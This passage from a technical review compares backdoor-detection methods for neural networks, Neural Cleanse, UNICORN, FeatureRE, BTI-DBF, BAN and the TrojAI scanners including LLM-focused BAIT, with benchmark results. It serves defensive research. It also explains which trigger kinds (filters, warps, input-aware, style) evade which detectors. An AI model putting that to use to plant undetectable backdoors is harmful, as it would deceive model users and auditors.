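The filters may not be the only reason for the low scores on filtered images. In its larger tests, *BEAGLE* lists the TrojAI filter backdoors as specific to one source class. If the filter backdoors in the small comparison were also source-specific, Neural Cleanse could have missed them for that reason alone, as it did with the polygons.

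The two versions of ABS provide clearer evidence that the form of the search matters. Switching from a patch to a linear colour change raised accuracy on the Nashville filter from 68% to 90%. This filter mainly changes one colour channel, so a linear formula suits it. The switch barely helped with the Toaster filter, which has a more complicated effect, and it lowered accuracy on both kinds of polygon.

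### How BEAGLE chooses a form

BEAGLE itself starts from examples of an attack. For each infected model, it takes ten images with the trigger and 100 clean images, and uses an image generator to separate each triggered image into a clean picture and a trigger. It tries both the mask-and-pattern formula and a more flexible one, then keeps whichever works better. In the flexible formula, each new pixel is a weighted sum of the nine pixels in the 3×3 block around its old position, plus a constant:

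x′ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉ + b

If the weights can take any value, the formula can express all three changes that a mask and a pattern cannot. Inversion needs a weight of −1 on the central pixel and a constant of 1. The contrast stretch needs a weight of 1.5 and a constant of −0.25, and a one-pixel shift needs a weight of 1 on a neighbour. The weights can vary across the image, so the formula can approximate a warp, and a penalty keeps nearby blocks similar. Each colour channel has its own sum, so the formula cannot mix colours as a sepia filter does.

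BEAGLE then groups similar triggers and uses their typical properties to guide searches in other models. The polygons in its TrojAI examples, for instance, had an average area of 1,317 pixels, or 2.6% of the image. When searching for similar triggers, BEAGLE applies no size penalty between 1,033 and 1,600 pixels and an increasing penalty outside that range.

Much of BEAGLE's advantage in the comparison comes from its access to three infected models for each kind of trigger. A tester with one unfamiliar model may have no examples of the attack. The flexible formula also finds changes that fool clean models. When the researchers added this formula to ABS and searched CIFAR-10 models for warps, the recovered changes worked 94% of the time in backdoored models and 80% in clean ones. With a threshold of 88%, the detector still classified 93% of models correctly, compared with 58% for the original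 ABS.

### Can people recognise the recovered triggers?

Casper and colleagues tested whether recovered triggers could help people identify a backdoor. They planted 12 triggers in a 50-layer ImageNet network: four patches, four styles and the four natural objects. Half of the patches and styles worked on only one source class. They gave each search method the target label and, where relevant, the source class, so they did not test whether the methods could find the infected labels.

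They used TABOR instead of Neural Cleanse. TABOR uses the same mask and pattern but adds penalties. For the style triggers, they gave TABOR a uniform mask over the whole image and relaxed its penalties. They also tested eight other methods. For each method, 100 people looked at ten recovered images per trigger and chose the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

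| Kind of trigger | Attack success rate | Correct answers with TABOR | Correct answers with all nine methods together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 92–98% | 20% | 58% |
| Styles | 82–100% | 27% | 8% |
| Natural objects | 31–43% | 9% | 81% |

TABOR did poorly on all three kinds of trigger, but its average on styles was the highest of the nine methods. The formula cannot explain its low score on patches, because a mask and a pattern can reproduce a pasted patch. The patches covered 8% of the image, much less than some patches TABOR had detected in its developers' tests. Casper and colleagues had also reproduced those earlier results for small triggers and adjusted the settings for ImageNet.

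The formula probably doesn't explain the result for natural objects either, because one of the other methods also pastes a patch into the image, and it led people to the right object 80% of the time. That method creates the patch with an image generator, whereas TABOR adjusts individual pixels. A realistic patch was enough for these four objects, but TABOR failed to produce one.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about Neural Cleanse, which detects a backdoor by finding an unusually small mask, even if nobody can recognise the patch. The experiment also covers only 12 triggers, and Casper and colleagues warn that the results may depend on the survey's design.

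Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) invited other researchers to improve on these results in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. The network also contained four secret natural triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries identified all four, although the triggers worked only 18 to 40% of the time. Both entries compared the network with a clean model, which is possible only if the tester has one for the same task.

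Several methods could now help people recognise patch and natural-object triggers, but style triggers remained difficult. The organisers suggest that current methods may be unable to recover style triggers in an interpretable form, or that people may be unable to recognise them from pictures. The second problem would not affect an automatic detector, because it only has to detect that a label responds abnormally.

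## Methods that search beyond fixed pixel patterns

Neural Cleanse describes every trigger as one fixed set of pixel changes. Four detectors from 2022 to 2024 drop this restriction. FeatureRE looks for a fixed pattern in the network's internal activations, and UNICORN searches for a way of representing images in which the trigger becomes simple. BTI-DBF first identifies the features the network uses for ordinary classification, and BAN changes the network's weights to expose the backdoor. All four can detect triggers that Neural Cleanse usually misses. But a less restricted search can also find more ways to fool a clean model, or fit the tester's few clean images too closely.

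### FeatureRE: a fixed pattern inside the network

A warp trigger moves different pixels in every photograph, but a backdoored network has to recognise it in all of them. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), Wang, Mei and colleagues therefore expected the trigger to produce roughly the same activations whatever else the image shows, and they built FeatureRE on this idea. They plotted activations from networks with six kinds of backdoor and found that most triggered images lay close to a common plane, while clean images did not.

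FeatureRE divides the network in two. The first part, A, ends at the last convolutional layer and turns an image x into a list of activations a = A(x), called features. The second part, B, turns the features into a label. A mask m and a pattern t then describe the trigger:

a′ = (1 − m) · a + m · t

This is the Neural Cleanse formula with activations instead of pixels. The mask selects the features that carry the backdoor, and the pattern gives the values that trigger it.

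An arbitrary set of activations might not correspond to any picture. FeatureRE therefore also trains a second network, F, to change the images themselves. F is a U-Net, a standard design that turns one image into another. The pattern t is the average of m · A(F(x)), the selected features of the changed images. The search adjusts F and m together to minimise

ℓ(y, B((1 − m) · a + m · t))

for each candidate label y, under three limits. The changed images must stay close to the originals, their selected features must vary little from image to image, and the mask may cover at most about 5% of the features. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if inserting the pattern sends more than 80% of clean images to the candidate label. This threshold applies to each label separately, so scattered results for the clean labels cannot hide the target label, as they can in Neural Cleanse.

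For each kind of trigger, the researchers tested 20 backdoored and 20 clean 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10. They did not include Neural Cleanse, but they did include K-Arm and TABOR, which use the same mask and pattern. The table shows the share of models each method classified correctly. The input-aware trigger comes from a network that generates a different pattern for every image.

| Trigger | TABOR | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
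|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Nashville filter | 55% | 50% | 93% |
| WaNet warp | 50% | 73% | 93% |
| Input-aware | 50% | 55% | 95% |

K-Arm was slightly better on patches but found none of the 20 filter backdoors. FeatureRE did less well on a clean-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to training images that already belong to the target class. Its accuracy was 85% on this network and 80% on some other designs. The researchers suspect that in this case the network mixes the trigger's features with those of the class, which would undermine the method's assumption.

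A U-Net usually has far more adjustable values than the 4,096 in Neural Cleanse's mask and pattern for a CIFAR-10 image, so without limits it could turn every picture into an example of the candidate class. To test how much the limits matter, the researchers loosened the limit on image changes, measured as the mean squared difference between normalised images, from 0.05 to 0.35. FeatureRE then caught all 20 input-aware backdoors instead of 18, but it raised three false alarms on 20 clean models instead of none.

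FeatureRE also uses a filter called Ex-Ray to discard triggers that come from ordinary differences between classes. As Reese and colleagues explain, Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest group of neurons that separates two classes, meaning that swapping these neurons' activations between images of the two classes also swaps the images' labels. It then finds the same kind of group for images with and without the recovered trigger. If the two groups overlap heavily, the trigger probably imitates a natural difference. Ex-Ray also improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%, so a tester can benefit from it without adopting a new search method.

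FeatureRE needs about ten clean images per class, or 100 in total for CIFAR-10. Its accuracy hardly changed with more images but dropped significantly with fewer, which the researchers attribute to problems such as overfitting. They report no error bars for different random seeds, so it is unclear whether FeatureRE's results vary less between runs than those of Neural Cleanse.

### UNICORN: searching for the right representation

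FeatureRE assumes that the trigger looks simple in one particular layer of the network. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, made the choice of representation part of the search. They write a triggered image as

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t)

where φ converts the image into another form and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. A sine wave shows why another form can help. It changes every pixel, but if φ lists the strength of each frequency in the image, the wave affects only a few values, and a small mask can cover them.

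The tester does not know φ, so UNICORN trains one U-Net to act as φ and another to act as its inverse while it searches for the mask and pattern. The search aims for a high success rate under four conditions:

- Converting an image and then converting it back must nearly restore the original.
- The mask may cover at most 10% of the converted image.
- The triggered image must look similar to the original, with a score above 0.85 on SSIM, a standard measure on which identical images score 1.
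- The trigger must work regardless of what else the image shows.

To check the last condition, UNICORN takes the activations that respond to the trigger in one image and combines them with the remaining activations from a different, clean image. The network should still predict the target label. In an experiment with eight kinds of trigger, the recovered triggers worked on 94% of unseen images with this condition and 65% without it. Adding the same condition to Neural Cleanse raised its accuracy on filter backdoors only from 52.5% to 55%, because a pixel mask and pattern still could not reproduce the filter.

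UNICORN reports a backdoor if a recovered trigger works more than 90% of the time. The researchers compared it with Neural Cleanse on 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks, using ten clean images per class.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse: backdoors detected | UNICORN: backdoors detected | Neural Cleanse: trigger works on unseen images | UNICORN: trigger works on unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 92.40% | 99.61% |
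| 1977 filter | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 63.63% | 96.54% |
| WaNet warp | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 61.90% | 99.95% |

Each method flagged one of 20 clean models. The count is the same for all three triggers, which suggests that the researchers reused the same clean models. If so, the results give less evidence about false alarms than tests on a new set of clean models for each trigger would.

Neural Cleanse detected as many patch backdoors as UNICORN when both used the same 100 images. Neural Cleanse's triggers also worked about 90% of the time against blended and sine-wave backdoors. In the *Isolate Trigger* tests, its triggers for sine waves had worked only 8% and 30% of the time. The datasets differ, but the new result supports the suspicion that poor settings contributed to the earlier failure.

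UNICORN's results also depended on the network. The researchers tried eight kinds of trigger on 11 combinations of network and dataset. In 5 of these 88 cases the recovered trigger worked less than 90% of the time, which is too low for UNICORN to report a backdoor. The lowest figure was 82%, for a trigger that reduces the number of colour levels in the image.

The broader search seems to need slightly more data for complicated triggers. The researchers compared the activations caused by the recovered trigger with those caused by the original. The match stopped improving at five clean images per class for a patch, but kept improving up to ten for a filter and for colour reduction. Ten per class is 100 images for CIFAR-10, far fewer than the original Neural Cleanse experiments used, though this comparison of activations covered only one network design.

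The paper describes the search as stable because its loss values fell smoothly in one example, and because attackers have successfully trained similar combinations of networks. A smooth loss curve shows that one run converged, but a second run might still find a different trigger, because with two U-Nets to train, many combinations of φ, mask and pattern could produce similar images. The search also takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse, which makes restarting it several times slower.

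### BTI-DBF: starting from the normal features

FeatureRE and UNICORN both make assumptions about the form of the trigger, then search for a trigger under every label. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* that this can fail for input-aware backdoors, where the images the two methods produced differed clearly from real triggered images, even in the network's features.

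Their own method, BTI-DBF, starts from the clean images, whose correct labels the tester knows. It looks for a mask m over the features that keeps what the network needs to classify these images correctly:

minimise over m: ℓ(y, B(A(x) · m)) − ℓ(y, B(A(x) · (1 − m)))

Here y is the correct label of image x, not a candidate target. The first term is small if the network can classify the image from the selected features, and the second favors a mask whose leftover features lead to wrong answers. BTI-DBF treats those leftover features as the ones that may carry a backdoor.

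It then trains a network G to change the images so that the normal features stay the same and the leftover ones move as far as possible:

minimise over G: ‖(A(x) − A(G(x))) · m‖ − ‖(A(x) − A(G(x))) · (1 − m)‖

Limiting the difference between x and G(x) keeps the change small. Neither step uses a candidate label, so the method needs one search instead of ten for CIFAR-10 or 1,283 for the YouTube Face model. Fewer searches can get stuck, but the result depends on a single mask.

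Xu, Huang and colleagues designed BTI-DBF to repair models and clean suspicious inputs. The repair can alternate between unlearning the current trigger and retraining G on the repaired network. Like AWM, this alternation partly addresses the problem of multiple valid triggers.

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested BTI-DBF as a detector on 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found a flaw in its first step. The table shows how many of 20 backdoored models each method detected.

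| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Original BTI-DBF | BTI-DBF with a mask penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 20 | 5 | 18 |
| Blended noise | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| WaNet warp | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| Input-aware | 0 | 19 | 20 |
| Colour reduction | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The original BTI-DBF did well on two triggers that Neural Cleanse never found, but failed on the fixed patterns that Neural Cleanse handled perfectly. It failed because nothing in the first step stops the mask from selecting every feature, which leaves the remaining part blank and the network able only to guess. With ten classes, uniform guessing gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, so the formula rewards this outcome even though the result reveals nothing about a backdoor. In one patch model with 8,192 features, the mask values added up to 8,054. Xu, Liu and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the mask, which fixed most of the failures.

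BTI-DBF can detect a backdoor without recovering its trigger accurately. *REFINE* (2025) used the method on two CIFAR-10 backdoors and recovered a BadNets patch well, but the pattern it found for a blended trigger differed greatly from the original. The paper argues that cleaning images with such a pattern may damage their normal content and leave the backdoor largely intact. Similarly, in tests by Xu, Liu and colleagues, a patch trigger worked 13% of the time after a BTI-DBF repair, but a blended trigger still worked 100% of the time.

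BTI-DBF does not reduce the need for clean data either. Its default is 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

### BAN: changing the weights to expose the backdoor

Xu, Liu and colleagues also developed their own detector, BAN, which doesn't reconstruct a trigger at all. It changes each weight w in the network slightly:

w′ = (1 + δ) · w

BAN lets δ differ for each neuron, up to a limit of 0.3 for CIFAR-10, and treats the network's bias terms in the same way. It adjusts these changes to cause as much error as possible on clean images. The errors spread over many labels if the network is clean, but a backdoored network classifies many of the images as the target label because the changes also activate the neurons that carry the shortcut.

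This test alone was unreliable because its performance varied widely when the researchers repeated the search for harmful weight changes. They attribute the variation to the random starting point. They therefore added the feature mask from BTI-DBF, with the penalty on its size. BAN runs the clean images through the changed network but passes on only the features outside the mask. If the predictions then concentrate on one label, BAN reports a backdoor.

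The mask made backdoored and clean networks easier to tell apart, but the paper does not report how much the verdicts still vary between runs. It does report this variation for repair, which retrains the network to classify clean images correctly despite harmful weight changes. Over five runs on a model with a colour-reduction backdoor, the trigger's success rate after repair averaged 2.28%, with a standard deviation of 0.72 percentage points.

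BAN's mask can also be sensitive to its settings. In one example, raising the weight on the size penalty from 0.7 to 0.8 reduced the sum of the mask values from 7,898 to 597, and at 0.9 it fell to 22. The researchers chose 0.75. A tester can watch for such sharp drops without knowing whether the model has a backdoor, but may need to adjust the weight for each new network.

BAN uses 1% of the training set for detection and 5% for repair (500 and 2,500 images for CIFAR-10). This is more than FeatureRE and UNICORN used, and the researchers leave detection without clean images to future work. BAN also doesn't produce a trigger that the tester can inspect or try on new images.

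### Five detectors on the same models

Xu, Liu and colleagues provide the most useful comparison. They ran all these methods on CIFAR-10 networks of three designs (ResNet-18, VGG16 and DenseNet-121), with 20 models of each design for every trigger and 20 clean ones. The table adds up the results for the three designs, so each number is out of 60. BTI-DBF is the version with the mask penalty.

| Models flagged, out of 60 | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | BAN |
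|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (false alarms) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Patch | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blended noise | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| WaNet warp | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Input-aware | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| Colour reduction | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| Overall accuracy | 60.6% | 72.5% | 78.6% | 86.4% | 97.2% |

Neural Cleanse found none of the input-aware backdoors and few of the colour-reduction ones, but it had no false alarms and beat FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF on patches and blended noise. The blended trigger was random noise at 20% opacity, with a mask norm about 13 times that of a white 4×4 square. With 500 clean images, Neural Cleanse still caught 59 of 60 models, so smaller substitutes for the trigger must have been easy to find. This suggests that neither an image-wide trigger nor a sample of this size is a serious obstacle in itself.

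Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that the newer methods do worse on patches because a patch leaves weaker traces in the features than a warp or an input-aware trigger. The extra constraints in these methods help them find strong backdoor features but can make them miss weak ones.

The false alarms are a high price for the added freedom. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have backdoors, in the same mix as in the table. At these rates, UNICORN would catch 81 of them but also flag 300 clean models, so nearly four out of five warnings would be wrong. Neural Cleanse would catch only about 53, with few or no false alarms. (Zero out of 60 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%.)

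UNICORN flagged a third of the clean models here, compared with one in 20 in its developers' tests. Settings probably explain much of the difference. With its default settings, UNICORN found a working trigger for every model, including the clean ones. With its defaults, FeatureRE could not detect even patches, although its developers had reached 98% on patches with the same dataset and a ResNet-18. Xu, Liu and colleagues adjusted the settings of both methods, but they were testing competitors to their own detector, and the developers might have found better ones.

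Reported running times for FeatureRE also differ. Wang, Mei and colleagues measured about 2.5 hours on an ImageNet model with 200 labels, using K-Arm to choose which labels to search. Xu, Liu and colleagues estimated more than 400 hours for 200 labels, at over two hours per label.

BAN had the best overall result, but its developers ran the comparison. It missed five blended backdoors, while Neural Cleanse missed one. On a vision transformer, BAN's repair reduced the success rate of a patch trigger to 3%, but that of a blended trigger only to 26%.

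### Results in the TrojAI programme

TrojAI is a tougher test because the organisers kept the test models secret and the teams competed on the same ones. Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's rounds. Their results cover 17 rounds and three teams, from Purdue University, Indiana University Bloomington and the research institute SRI. The table groups the AUC scores by task.

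| Task | Rounds | Best AUC in each round | Lowest AUC listed for any team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86–0.93 | 0.61 |
| Text analysis | 5 | 0.92–0.95 | 0.75 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android apps | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The teams' scores on the same models could differ widely, ranging from 0.61 to 0.93 in the image round of February 2021. A good score for trigger inversion in general is therefore weak evidence of how well any particular implementation performs.

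Some of the highest scores come from methods that do not strictly invert a trigger. For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, SRI measured how small changes in the input affected the model's decisions. A separate classifier, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, then decided whether the model had a backdoor. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this method does not explicitly reconstruct a trigger.

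ODSCAN, the Purdue team's scanner for object detectors, looks only for polygon-shaped patches because an attacker can stick a patch on a real object but cannot easily change a whole scene. In tests on 594 models, it averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification. Narrowing the search this way works as long as the attacker uses a patch. Clean object detectors also have natural weaknesses that let some patches succeed more than half the time, so ODSCAN considers the model's confidence as well as the success rate.

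Language models pose a different search problem because text consists of separate tokens (words or parts of words), and gradient descent cannot move gradually from one to another. Two TrojAI methods, PICCOLO and DBS, therefore search over weighted mixtures of all the words or tokens in the vocabulary. A mixture can change the model's output even if no real token does, so DBS gradually pushes the search towards single tokens. Ordinary words typical of a class can also look like triggers. For example, adding "terrible" to a film review may make a model without a backdoor classify it as negative. PICCOLO tries to exclude such cases by checking whether the model is unusually sensitive to the suspected words. It had an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models. For models that generate text, BAIT looks for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. It tries each token as the start of that text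 and checks whether the model continues it with unusual confidence after ordinary prompts. In tests on 125 large language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that searched for the trigger and the target text together. Since BAIT looks for a fixed text, it would probably miss a backdoor that only changes the tone or quality of the answers.

Reese and colleagues still list large, complex and changing triggers among the limits of trigger inversion, along with multiple triggers for one label and triggers that resemble ordinary data. They also cite the computing time and careful tuning that the search needs. They note that most methods still assume a trigger that is consistent and small in either the pixels or the features. By default, FeatureRE limits the trigger to 5% of the features, and UNICORN limits it to 10% of the converted image. With the 10% limit,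 the match between UNICORN's recovered trigger and the original fell from 0.88 for a 3×3-pixel patch to 0.77 for a 9×9 patch, on a scale where 1 means that both produce the same pattern of activations.
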